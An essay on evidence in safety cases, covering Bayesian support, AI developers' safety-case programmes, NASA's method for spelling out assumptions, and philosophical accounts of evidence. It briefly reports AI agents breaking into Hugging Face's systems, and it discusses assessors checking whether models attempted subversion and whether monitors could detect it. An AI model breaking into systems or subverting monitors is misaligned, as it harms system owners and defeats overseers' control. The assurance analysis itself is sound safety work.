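# Evidence in safety cases: what supports a safety claim, and whether its assumptions can be relied on

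## Safety cases and the two questions about their evidence

A safety case is an organised argument, built on evidence, for the claim that a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, aircraft and self-driving cars, and some AI developers now do too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Assurance in fields such as energy and transport had traditionally meant following detailed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how critics turned against this approach after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, arguing that it gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole.

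In a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A developer who reports that the design follows a standard, or that the company ran the best tests available, must also explain why those facts give sufficient assurance that the system is safe.

Buhl and colleagues describe the usual division of labour. The developer writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to build, buy, license or release a system. A reviewer, preferably independent, examines it, and then a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator does both. Separating the roles matters because whoever writes the safety case usually wants approval. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and keep revising it after the decision, until they take the system out of service.

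### The parts, in one example

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the vocabulary that most recent work on AI safety cases shares. A claim is a statement that can be true or false about a property of something. The top claim is the overall conclusion, which the developer usually breaks into smaller claims. An argument is the reasoning that leads from what people know or assume to the claim.

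They define evidence less helpfully, as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts which lead directly to a claim. By that definition, a test report that later proves worthless was never evidence, yet reviewers need a word for material they have not yet judged. It is better to use "item of evidence" for any test result, record or analysis that someone states as a proposition and offers in support of a claim, whether or not it succeeds in supporting that claim. Its success depends on further propositions, stated or unstated, which are the background assumptions.

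Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free online account can use, while an automated assistant watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk in this context, meaning that its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer lists "red lines", which are dangerous capabilities the model must lack, and claims for each one that the model has not reached it.

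The evidence includes a report on capability tests, a report from outsiders who attacked the model to find its weaknesses, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the model's capabilities. The stated assumptions include a margin for growth, which covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues do not vouch for a safety case of this form as sufficient or sound.

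Their caution is reasonable, because no test of a language model can measure a chance of one in ten million per year. Testers report that the model failed certain tasks. To infer the top claim from that result, a reader has to accept that the tasks fairly measured the capability, that the experts drew the red lines in the right places, and that a model below all of them could not cause a catastrophe by a route nobody listed. The argument should supply those steps, but authors sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues complain that one published framework rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

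### When an item supports a claim

This example applies invented numbers to one red line. The claim H is that the model cannot break into a company's network without human help. The evidence E is that the model failed every task in a hacking test. The background B includes the assumption that the testers worked hard to get the model's best performance, with good prompts, suitable tools and plenty of attempts.

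E supports H given B when

P(H | E and B) > P(H | B).

This means that among the possibilities in which B is true, learning E makes H more probable. Evidential support is therefore a relation between E, H and B. "E supports H" is incomplete without B, much as "Leeds is to the north" is incomplete without saying north of where.

To find out how strongly E supports H, a reviewer can compare how probable the item would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. This is the likelihood ratio, one of several measures of support in use:

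P(E | H and B) / P(E | not-H and B).

Suppose an incapable model would fail every task 95% of the time, since it might occasionally pass one by luck, and a capable model would fail every task only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after learning E equal the likelihood ratio times the odds on H beforehand, so a reviewer who started at even odds would end up 95% confident in H. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it (provided the claim was neither certain nor impossible to begin with).

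Suppose the results were the same, but the testers had spent only one afternoon, with careless prompts and no tools, so that even a capable model would have had an 80% chance of failing every task. The likelihood ratio is now 0.95 / 0.80, a little under 1.2, and the reviewer who started at even odds moves only to 54%.

Evidence can also strongly support a claim without making it highly probable. Suppose the reviewer began by thinking it only 5% likely that the model lacked the skill, perhaps because a similar model from another company had it. With the diligent testers and the ratio of 19, the probability of H rises from 5% to 50%, which is a large increase but still leaves H as likely to be false as true. If H instead stood at 99% beforehand, the careless afternoon of testing would lift it only to about 99.2%. A developer who cited that test as the reason for confidence would be misleading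 the reader, because H was already highly probable without it.

All these calculations take B as given, so they don't show whether the testers were diligent. A reviewer who has doubts can include them in the calculation. Suppose it is 70% likely that the testers were diligent and 30% likely that they were careless, whether or not the model is capable. A capable model would then fail every task with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 0.275, and the likelihood ratio drops from 19 to about 3.5. Starting from even odds, the reviewer now reaches 78%. This is more honest than pretending to be certain, but the 70% figure also needs support, and that support will have its own assumptions.

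### The descriptive and the normative question

Any item in a safety case raises two questions. The descriptive question is whether, and how strongly, the item supports the claim given stated background assumptions. The normative question is whether, for a particular decision, those assumptions may be relied on and the resulting support is enough. Whether the two can be kept fully apart is disputed, but they often get different answers. A reviewer may agree that the failed hacking tasks would be strong evidence if the testers had been diligent, but refuse to proceed on the assumption that they were. Another reviewer, having watched the testers work, may accept every assumption but conclude that the failures give little support because the tasks were so hard that even a dangerous model would have failed them.

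"Descriptive" can mean two things that are easily confused. The first is describing what people in fact treat as evidence, by surveying documents or sitting in on review meetings. Lee and colleagues did this when they reviewed AI safety cases and sorted the evidence into seven families, including empirical tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from operation. Their list shows what is offered as evidence, but not whether any particular item supports its claim, since a whole profession might accept a type of test report for years out of habit.

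A reviewer needs to know how the item bears on the claim, given the assumptions. This relation does not vary with custom. If two reviewers agree on every probability in the hacking example, they must agree on the ratio of 19, even if one works for the developer and the other for a critic of the developer. But they have to agree on quite a lot. Nobody has a table of how often capable models fail every task in a given test, so the 5% is an estimate, and B has to include whatever led to it. When two experts disagree about how strong an item is, they have often put different assumptions into B without noticing.

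The normative question also has two parts: whether the assumptions are well founded, and whether a board is entitled to rely on them. Whether the testers were diligent is a matter of fact, but whether a board may assume so on the testers' word alone depends on what the board owes the people who would bear the harm. An assumption can be true even though nobody was entitled to rely on it, because nobody had checked it.

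The remaining part is whether the support is enough for the stakes. Suppose that releasing a safe system brings a gain G, releasing an unsafe one brings a loss L, and holding the system back brings neither. If p is the probability that the system is safe, release is worthwhile on average only when p × G exceeds (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (L + G). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%, and the reviewer who reached 95% can approve. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the threshold is 99.9%, and the same reviewer should refuse on the same evidence. Because the threshold depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain, testing cannot settle how much testing is enough. Real decisions are messier, because people also disagree about how to count losses and who should bear them.

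### How far AI developers use safety cases

The argument for using safety cases in AI has the same three parts. The evidence is that several dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades, and the claim is that safety cases will help keep advanced AI systems safe. Feakins and colleagues point out that this assumes AI developers carry over the techniques that made safety cases useful elsewhere. If developers borrow only the name, the nuclear industry's history doesn't support the claim.

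Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have taken too little from other industries such as aviation. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Much of the writing on AI safety cases, by contrast, concerns the dangerous things a finished model did not do in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. Lee and colleagues see a difficulty in AI systems themselves, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may later change the model without telling those who built on it. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, though most practitioners believe they do.

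AI developers have begun adopting safety cases anyway. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. OpenAI made the most detailed recent commitments, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

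The journalist 卜 reports the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not write the safety case writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to reply. Safety engineers call such a hole a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company activates a plan to pause all affected runs. This is a sensible way to treat background assumptions because it obliges the company to act when one of them comes into doubt.

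These guidelines address part of the complaint from Feakins and colleagues, because they apply while a model is still in training. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover a model's use inside the company or its release. By November, OpenAI required researchers to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced, and says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. All of this is OpenAI's own account of its conduct. In September, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full programme would be far ahead of existing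 practice, but was unsure that it would be enough.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The second claim is a background assumption for the first, because finding no attempts is weak evidence that there were none if the monitors would have missed them.

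How well Apollo can check that assumption depends on what OpenAI lets it see. In thezvi's judgement, the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

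## A rock, a pilot's licence and a hazard assessment: NASA's way of spelling out evidence

An outside assessor can check an assumption only after somebody has noticed it. In April 2023 a group from NASA, the University of Glasgow and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation published a method for finding and recording the assumptions behind an item of evidence. *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) argues that people in safety engineering rely heavily on the word "evidence" without agreeing on what it means. The group tries the method on a broken window and three examples from aviation.

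### Why nothing is evidence by itself

Someone finds a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. Depending on what she wants to explain, she may take it as evidence that a rock broke the window or that a rock scratched the floor. The rock is the same either way, so being evidence can't be a property of the rock. McCardel and colleagues conclude that X is always evidence of some Y, and that anyone who merely calls X "evidence" has left out the Y. The Y is often obvious, but in a safety review it may not be. Two people can agree that a test report is evidence while one means evidence that the software is reliable and the other means only evidence that somebody ran the tests.

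Y has to be something that can be true or false, because evidence of Y makes Y more likely to be true. Evidence for a theory is evidence that the theory is true, and evidence for a course of action, such as grounding a fleet of aircraft, is evidence that the action is sensible. Whether grounding the fleet is sensible depends on the costs as well as on the state of the aircraft.

McCardel and colleagues treat X as a proposition too. A rock is neither true nor false, so it can't be a premise in an argument, but "there is a rock on the floor beyond the broken window" can. Stating evidence this way helps when items are nested. A photograph of the rock is evidence that the rock was there, and the rock's being there is evidence about the window. Someone who offers the photograph as evidence about the window has skipped the first step, which fails if the photograph is of a different room. Sun and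 Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, had already proposed something similar for safety engineering, using the term "evidence assertions" for the smallest statements that an engineer can draw from the source data.

Two people can also agree that the rock is on the floor but disagree about whether it is evidence that a rock broke the window, because one of them believes it had been lying there all week. McCardel and colleagues say that whether something counts as evidence is relative to an epistemic situation, which is roughly what a given person already believes. They take this concept of evidence from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who treats it as one of several. Whether the rock was there all week is still a question of fact, and once both people have written their beliefs down as premises, they know which fact to look into.

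X, Y and the background beliefs correspond to the item E, the claim H and the background B in the hacking example. The NASA group adds a way to find out what belongs in B.

### What a speaker endorses by using the word

If an engineer tells a review board that a hazard assessment is evidence that her team has found the aircraft's hazards, she implies that the team did the assessment, that such assessments help to find hazards, and that the team probably has found them. McCardel and colleagues point out that someone who calls X evidence of Y usually endorses X, the inference from X to Y, and Y itself. A speaker who thought Y was false would normally say "misleading evidence".

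She hasn't argued for any of this. The endorsement of Y is the most likely to mislead. In the hacking example, a strong test result raised one reviewer's confidence only from 5% to 50%. Calling that result "evidence that the model is safe" would be accurate in one sense, but most listeners would think the model was more likely safe than not. McCardel and colleagues therefore recommend writing out the argument without the word "evidence".

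### The four steps, on the broken window

The author first states X as a proposition, then Y. The third step, finding the background beliefs, is the hard one. The author imagines a smart and generally well-informed opponent who accepts X but denies Y, and asks what this person might believe that would justify the denial. Wherever the author believes the contrary, they add that contrary belief to the argument as a premise. Finally, the author assembles the argument and chooses a qualifier, such as "likely" or "very likely", to match the strength of the support.

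With the window, the opponent might believe that the rock was already there, or that some other object nearby did the damage. An author who disagrees on both points ends up with this:

- X: A rock is lying on the floor beyond the broken window.
- B1: The rock was somewhere else until the window broke.
- B2: No other object near the window would have broken it if someone had thrown it.
- Therefore, likely, Y: A rock broke the window.

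Each added premise makes the inference more reasonable. The author doesn't need to add that rocks can break glass, because the opponent is well informed and agrees. But the premises don't guarantee Y. Somebody could have broken the window with a hammer, taken the hammer away and put a rock on the floor, so the conclusion has to include the word "likely".

McCardel and colleagues offer only loose guidance on choosing the qualifier. An author can ask how well the conclusion would explain the evidence. For example, a rock coming through the window is a fairly good explanation for a rock on the floor. McCardel and colleagues distrust precise figures for confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) found that proposed techniques for producing such figures can give implausible results.

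### The pilot and the hazard assessment

The next claim is that a pilot called Jess is eligible and fit to fly.

- X: Jess meets the eligibility criteria for the aircraft, which require a licence, a medical certificate and a rating for that type of aircraft.
- B1: The licence covers a codified body of knowledge and skills specific to operating aircraft safely and efficiently.
- B2: The medical certificate covers the conditions and medical history that bear on hazards in operation.
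- B3: The type rating covers the additional operational and safety features of particular types of aircraft.
- Therefore, very likely, Y: Jess is eligible and fit for flight.

McCardel and colleagues explain the "very likely" by noting that Jess might have taken antihistamines for a cold, or might not have rested enough. It is odd that they leave this to the qualifier, because an opponent who accepted all of Jess's paperwork and still thought her unfit would probably have this in mind. By their own rule, an author who believes that Jess is rested should add that as a premise. Unlike "very likely", that premise can be checked before take-off by asking Jess how she slept.

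The hazard assessment is more central to a real safety case. In an Aircraft Functional Hazard Assessment, engineers go through what the aircraft has to do and work out how failures could endanger it.

- X: A team has conducted an Aircraft Functional Hazard Assessment.
- B1: Appropriate people conducted it according to standard practice.
- B2: The specifications of the aircraft and its operation that they assumed are accurate.
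- B3: Their assumptions about how the crew would deal with hazardous states are accurate.
- B4: The relevant aviation regulators have endorsed the assessment process.
- Therefore, very likely, Y: The team has identified the aircraft's hazards and characterised them adequately.

McCardel and colleagues arrive at these premises by listing ways the assessment could have gone wrong. The team might have lacked experience or been incomplete. The designers might have changed the aircraft afterwards. The crew might react differently than the team expected, making a hazard more severe. B1, B2 and B3 answer these doubts. McCardel and colleagues also mention that the aircraft might be of a novel type, with new ways of failing. The premises are weaker here, because they don't include the claim that the standard process works for this type of aircraft. B4 comes nearest, but a regulator's endorsement is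 only a reason to think that the process works, and the regulator may have been thinking of older designs.

Even so, the exercise soon proves useful. A reviewer can check only one thing in the bare statement that a team has done a hazard assessment, but five in the expanded argument. For example, the reviewer can look up who was on the team, compare the assumed specifications with the current design, and ask pilots whether they would react as assumed.

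### Should the argument be deductive?

Adding one more premise would make the window argument deductive, meaning that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. The premise is that whenever a rock lies beyond a broken window, was somewhere else until the window broke, and is the only thing nearby that could have done the damage, a rock broke the window. McCardel and colleagues advise against adding it. The premise is too strong, since the person with the hammer is a counterexample. Asserting it assumes that no such counterexample exists, which an opponent who accepts X and denies Y has no reason to grant. Adding it would also make the argument look stronger than it is, which defeats the purpose of writing the argument out to see how strong it is.

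Their software example comes close to breaking this rule. The claim is that a piece of aircraft software satisfies its requirements, and X is that assessors found it to meet the objectives of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. The background premises are that the assessors were qualified, that an assessment by qualified people is enough to show that the software meets the objectives, and that meeting them ensures adequate quality in this software. If "adequate quality" means satisfying the requirements, the premises guarantee the conclusion, so the words "very likely" are unnecessary. The last premise is the kind of conditional they warned against, limited to a single piece of software.

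Eight years earlier, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had argued for deductive steps in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). He separates evidential steps, which lead from test results and records to a claim, from reasoning steps, which lead from several claims to a further claim. He accepts that evidential steps can't be deductive. Reviewers weigh the evidence together and treat the claim as a "settled fact" once the weight passes some threshold, which they can set lower for less critical parts of a system. But he wants every reasoning step to be deductive, so that all the doubt is in the evidential steps.

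Rushby argues that if subclaims only suggest a claim, without guaranteeing it, the step is either a fallacy or missing an assumption that would make it deductive. It would be irresponsible for the author to leave out that assumption if she knows anything about it, and if she knows nothing about it, she can't estimate how much doubt it introduces. She may then be tempted to add extra claims just in case, and no reviewer can tell when there are enough. Rushby prefers deductive steps mainly because they give the reviewer a definite task, which is to look for a way the subclaims could all be true and the claim false. Reviewers can also check such steps one at a time, which matters when an argument is too large for anybody to hold in mind.

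Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, made deductive steps part of their method for building and assessing safety cases, arguing that such steps leave doubts with "nowhere to hide". They treat the finished argument as a proof in ordinary language whose premises are plausible rather than certain. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call this Natural Language Deductivism, a term coined as a pejorative by a critic, Govier, which they say they adopt with pride. They ask for deductive steps "whenever possible", a slightly weaker requirement than Rushby's original proposal.

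### Both views on one hazard assessment

The hazard assessment is a good test because Bloomfield and Rushby discuss hazards too. In their method, an argument that goes through the hazards one by one needs a side-claim, an extra subclaim whose job is to make the step deductive. Spelled out, the step would look like this:

- The designers have adequately controlled every hazard on the list, alone and in combination.
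- Side-claim: The list contains all of the aircraft's hazards.
- Therefore: The designers have adequately controlled all of the aircraft's hazards.

This argument is deductive. Without the side-claim it would be a bad argument, because nobody would notice a hazard missing from the list. Bloomfield and Rushby would then support the side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The NASA group makes nearly the same inference, from the assessment to the claim that the team has identified the hazards, and neither group considers it deductive.

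So the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. McCardel and colleagues object to forcing deductive form on an appeal to evidence, which Rushby doesn't want to do either. In an appendix they give an argument that goes from claims to a claim: the software satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, and those requirements include the ones needed to ensure that it meets its safety objectives, so it meets them. They ask readers whether this argument is deductive and leave the question open, though it appears to be. A safety case could reasonably contain both deductive and non-deductive arguments, and in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, Holloway (2023) revised his notation for safety arguments so that authors can mark which are deductive.

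The two versions still differ in what happens after the evidential step. Suppose the aircraft is a new kind of electric model, and a competent team following standard practice misses the way a fire could spread between its batteries. In the NASA version, the premises can all be true and the conclusion false, but the author claimed only that the conclusion was "very likely". In the Assurance 2.0 version, the reviewers accept that the side-claim meets the threshold, and the rest of the argument uses it as a settled fact. If a safety case relies on 20 such claims, each independent and 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby are aware of this kind of problem. They let assessors carry probabilities up through an argument that has already passed the logical test, and ask them to record the remaining doubts. The NASA procedure makes the "very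 likely" explicit in a single inference but has no method for combining 20 such inferences.

The battery example also exposes a weakness in Rushby's argument about gaps. A reviewer may have some idea how large a gap is without knowing what is in it. If assessments of comparable aircraft had missed a serious hazard one time in ten, she could estimate the doubt from that record. Rushby could reply that the record belongs with the evidence for the side-claim. That seems right, but it means that somebody can estimate the doubt, and that the estimate has to be kept when the claim is treated as a settled fact.

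Rushby himself raises the more philosophical objection that no reasoning step about an aircraft is strictly deductive, because even a simple physical law has exceptions that nobody can list in full. For example, a heated metal bar grows in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. Rushby concedes that it is hubris to claim a step is deductive, but he thinks the claim is useful. He expects an author who lists the conditions and adds "this is where we make our stand" to get a tougher review than one who admits that there may be other conditions. McCardel and colleagues expect the admission to work better, since it makes the weakness visible even to people without specialist knowledge. Both sides are predicting how reviewers behave, based on what seems plausible. Someone could test the predictions by giving reviewers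 the same flawed argument in both forms.

Recent work on safety cases hasn't settled on either view. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Natural Language Deductivism to AI but allows inductive steps that cross a threshold fixed in advance. Inductive steps make a conclusion only probable or credible.

Lee and colleagues want AI developers to combine deduction with statistics, analogy and other kinds of reasoning, unlike traditional engineering, which they say relies mostly on deduction. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, describe current practice as full of merely inductive steps. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) goes directly against Rushby by attaching two graded judgements to every step: how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how credible it is if the premise is false.

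### When are the assumptions good enough?

McCardel and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only a rough guide to finding the background beliefs. The guide depends on how good an opponent the author can imagine, and it reveals only beliefs the two would disagree about. The restriction to disputed beliefs is deliberate, because it saves the author from listing things like the laws of thermodynamics. But if a whole profession is wrong about how batteries fail, the author and her imagined opponent will probably share the mistaken belief, so she won't list it.

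The procedure has no rule for deciding whether a listed assumption can be relied on. In the hazard example, B1 is the assumption that "appropriate" people did the assessment. A reviewer still has to decide how much experience is appropriate and whether to take the company's word that the assessors had it. The procedure also has no rule for deciding whether "very likely" is good enough. That depends on what happens if the claim is false, and "very likely" would be enough for some claims about a cargo drone over the sea but might not be for an airliner. The procedure helps a great deal with the descriptive question, but it helps with the normative question mainly by showing reviewers which assumptions they have to decide about.

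Bloomfield and Rushby have a partial answer, which they explain with an older example of Holloway's. A teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The case for Tim is that he has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual. (Jess's list lacks this last point.) Bloomfield and Rushby ask how the father could know that these four points are the most important, or that they are sufficient. They propose that specialists develop a separate theory of safe driving by young men, using accident statistics and known risk factors, and that the argument about Tim refer to it. The specialists would then decide which assumptions matter. The father would still have to judge whether the theory is credible and whether it applies to Tim.

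Every answer of this kind needs support in turn, and an author has to stop somewhere. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, noticed that safety engineers use "evidence" to mean the process of finding something out, the information it produces, or a document. With a hazard assessment, that could be the team's work, the list of hazards or the report. They also observed that an author could replace any item of evidence with further argument. Instead of citing the report, she could use training records and minutes to argue that the team was qualified, used a sound method and checked the list. She could then replace the training records with an argument about the training.

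Graydon and Holloway found no clear guidance in the general theory of informal argument on when to cite an item and when to argue further. Disciplines such as law have their own practical rules, and McCardel and colleagues mention that the United States federal courts share a single standard for admissible evidence. Graydon and Holloway wanted something comparable for safety arguments, so they proposed a model for citing evidence and an extension to the Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to diagram safety arguments.

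One rule of thumb is to cite the report if an imagined, well-informed opponent would accept everything needed to rely on it, and to argue further if not. To keep the argument short enough to read, Bloomfield and Rushby would cite evidence that a competent team followed accepted practice, use the team's list of hazards, and leave the details of the analysis in separate documents that reviewers can look up. But an assumption about how quickly the crew will respond to a warning may then be in a document that a busy reviewer never opens.

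## Chipped stones and measles spots: how philosophers make evidence depend on assumptions

The NASA procedure rests on the idea that something is evidence only in light of what somebody already believes. Philosophers of science had been arguing over that idea for decades. Their argument matters for safety reviews because, if background beliefs decide what counts as evidence, it isn't obvious on what grounds one reviewer can tell another that he has misread the evidence.

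Helen Longino (1979) stated the idea unusually clearly in *Evidence and Hypothesis*. She asked what leads anyone to take one thing as evidence for another, leaving aside what makes evidence good. She called this aim descriptive, and hoped that dealing with it first would make normative questions easier to ask.

### A child with red spots

A mother finds red spots on her daughter's stomach and concludes that the child has measles. Longino asks why she concludes this and not, say, that the moon is blue. The spots alone don't explain it. The mother must also believe something that connects spots with measles. Longino keeps the spots the same and changes the belief:

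- If the mother believes that red spots are a symptom of measles, she takes them as evidence that her daughter has measles.
- If she believes that red spots are a symptom of a stomach disorder, she takes them as evidence of a stomach disorder.
- If she believes that red spots go with good health and good fortune, she takes them as evidence that her daughter is well.

In another version, a fortune teller has told the mother that spots on a certain day will mean measles. She reaches the usual conclusion, but she should lose confidence in it if the fortune teller turns out to be a fraud, while a mother who relied on the spots as a symptom has no reason to.

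Longino compares background beliefs to the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. The match wouldn't light without oxygen, but people say that striking it caused the flame, because they expect oxygen to be there. In the same way, people cite the spots as evidence of measles and leave out the belief that spots are a symptom of it.

She doesn't use probabilities, but the same thing happens with them. Suppose one doctor thinks that 90% of children with measles have spots like these, and 3% of other children do, so her likelihood ratio is 30. A colleague agrees about the 90%, but believes that a harmless rash is going round the school and that 60% of the other children have it, so his ratio is 1.5. If both began by thinking measles 10% likely and do the arithmetic correctly, then after seeing the same spots she ends up at 77% and he ends up at 14%.

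Longino argues that scientists are in the same position. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley heated a mercury compound and collected a gas in which things burned unusually brightly. He believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston, so he took the bright flames as evidence that the gas was ordinary air with its phlogiston removed. Antoine Lavoisier believed that metals combine with part of the air when heated. He paid more attention to where the gas had come from, and took its source as evidence that it was a new gas, which he later named oxygen.

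Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, said that Priestley and Lavoisier saw different things. Longino disagrees, because Lavoisier first worked out his account from Priestley's own description of the experiment. Someone who rejected Priestley's theory could therefore still use his description. This means that two people with conflicting assumptions can agree on what happened and start from there.

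### Who used the stones?

Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) discusses theories of human evolution. Some give the leading role to men who hunted, others to women who gathered. Chipped stones from early human sites fit both kinds of theory.

A supporter of the hunting theory takes these chipped stones as evidence that men hunted at this site. The supporter reasons that somebody chipped the stones to give them an edge, that hunting drove early humans to make tools, and that men did the hunting. The last two claims come from a wider story about human origins. In that story, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Prehistoric men hunted and women gathered?* (2021) recounts, men's hunting gave early humans upright walking and big brains as well as tools.

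A supporter of the gathering theory starts from the same chipped edges. She assumes that gathering supplied most of the food, that women did it, and that people would first have made tools for the work that fed them, such as digging up roots and cutting plants. Given these assumptions, she takes the stones as evidence that women were gathering. According to IAI's *The myth of man the hunter*, women who entered anthropology in the 1960s and 1970s pointed out that hunting supplied only a small part of the calories people needed.

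Both theories predict chipped stones, so the stones by themselves hardly favour either. Their sharp edges don't show who used them. Each side reaches its conclusion by adding an assumption about who made tools and what for, and these assumptions are most of what the two sides disagree about.

Archaeologists can look for evidence about those assumptions too. The magazine SAPIENS explains that the hunting model relies largely on comparisons with recent hunter-gatherers, and reports a study of early burials in the Americas that contained hunting tools. Of the 27 skeletons whose sex the researchers could determine, 41% were probably female. This counts against the assumption that only men hunted big game, if people were buried with tools they had used themselves. Someone who thinks the tools were gifts from mourners can accept these figures and still deny that the women hunted.

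### Hempel: evidence by logical form

Carl Hempel had hoped to define evidence without such assumptions. In "Studies in the Logic of Confirmation", which Longino criticises at length, he looked for a test that anyone could apply by inspecting the form of two sentences, as a logician can check an argument without knowing what it is about.

His definition uses the "development" of a hypothesis, which is what the hypothesis would mean if only certain objects existed. If the hypothesis is that all ravens are black and the only object is *a*, the development is "if *a* is a raven, then *a* is black". An observation report directly confirms a hypothesis if the report entails the hypothesis's development for the objects the report mentions. A report also confirms whatever follows from the hypotheses it directly confirms.

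In symbols, the hypothesis is

(x)(Ax → Bx),

and its development for a is Aa → Ba. The report "a is a raven and a is black" entails this, as it should. But so does "a is not a raven and a is not black", because an "if" sentence of this kind is true whenever its first part is false. A white elephant therefore confirms that all ravens are black. Longino's version has a white elephant confirming that all grass is green. Hempel knew about this consequence and accepted it.

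A white elephant may slightly support the hypothesis that all ravens are black if someone picked it at random from everything that isn't black, because the object could have been a raven, which would have refuted the hypothesis. If someone instead went to look at an elephant and noted its colour, the observation couldn't have refuted the hypothesis, because an elephant can't be a raven. The sentence "this is a white elephant" is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a background assumption about how the observer chose the object.

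Longino's more damaging objection is that Hempel's definition works only if the report and the hypothesis share some vocabulary, and in most interesting science they don't. For example, physicists support claims about electrons with reports about tracks in cloud chambers. Hempel himself had made this observation to show that no set of rules could lead from observations to new theories. Longino points out that it also rules out his definition, because it takes a belief about how electrons behave to connect the tracks with electrons. Longino (1996) later gave a simpler example, in which the data are correlations and the hypothesis is about causes.

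She allows that Hempel's approach may suit hypotheses that merely generalise from observations, such as Boyle's law about the pressure and volume of a gas. Few claims in a safety case are generalisations of this kind. "Every valve in this batch opened at the right pressure" might be one, but "the cooling system will not fail in an earthquake" is not.

### Glymour: using a theory to test itself

Clark Glymour accepted that something has to connect the data with the hypothesis, and he let the theory under test supply the connection, an approach he later called bootstrapping. Longino cites his "Relevant Evidence" (1975) as a good study of how scientists need further hypotheses, from the same theory or another, to get from a hypothesis to exact data.

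Roughly, data confirm a hypothesis relative to a theory if we can use the theory to calculate an instance of the hypothesis from the data, and if the same calculation on different data would have given a counterexample. The second condition keeps the procedure from being trivially circular.

Suppose an engineer wants to test the hypothesis that the voltage across a component equals the current through it multiplied by a fixed resistance. She has meters for voltage and current but can't measure the resistance directly. She reads 10 volts and 2 amps and uses the hypothesis itself to calculate a resistance of 5 ohms. She then raises the voltage to 20 volts, which should give a current of 4 amps if the hypothesis is right. A reading of 4 amps would confirm the hypothesis even though she used it to interpret the first reading, because she could have got a different reading, such as 3 amps, that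 counted against it.

This confirmation is relative to a theory, and rival theories can each pass on their own terms. A believer in phlogiston could use the brightness of a candle to calculate how much phlogiston a gas had lost, while a believer in oxygen could use it to calculate how much oxygen the gas contained. Either calculation could have conflicted with a later measurement, so neither is trivial. If both survive, bootstrapping doesn't determine which theory to use.

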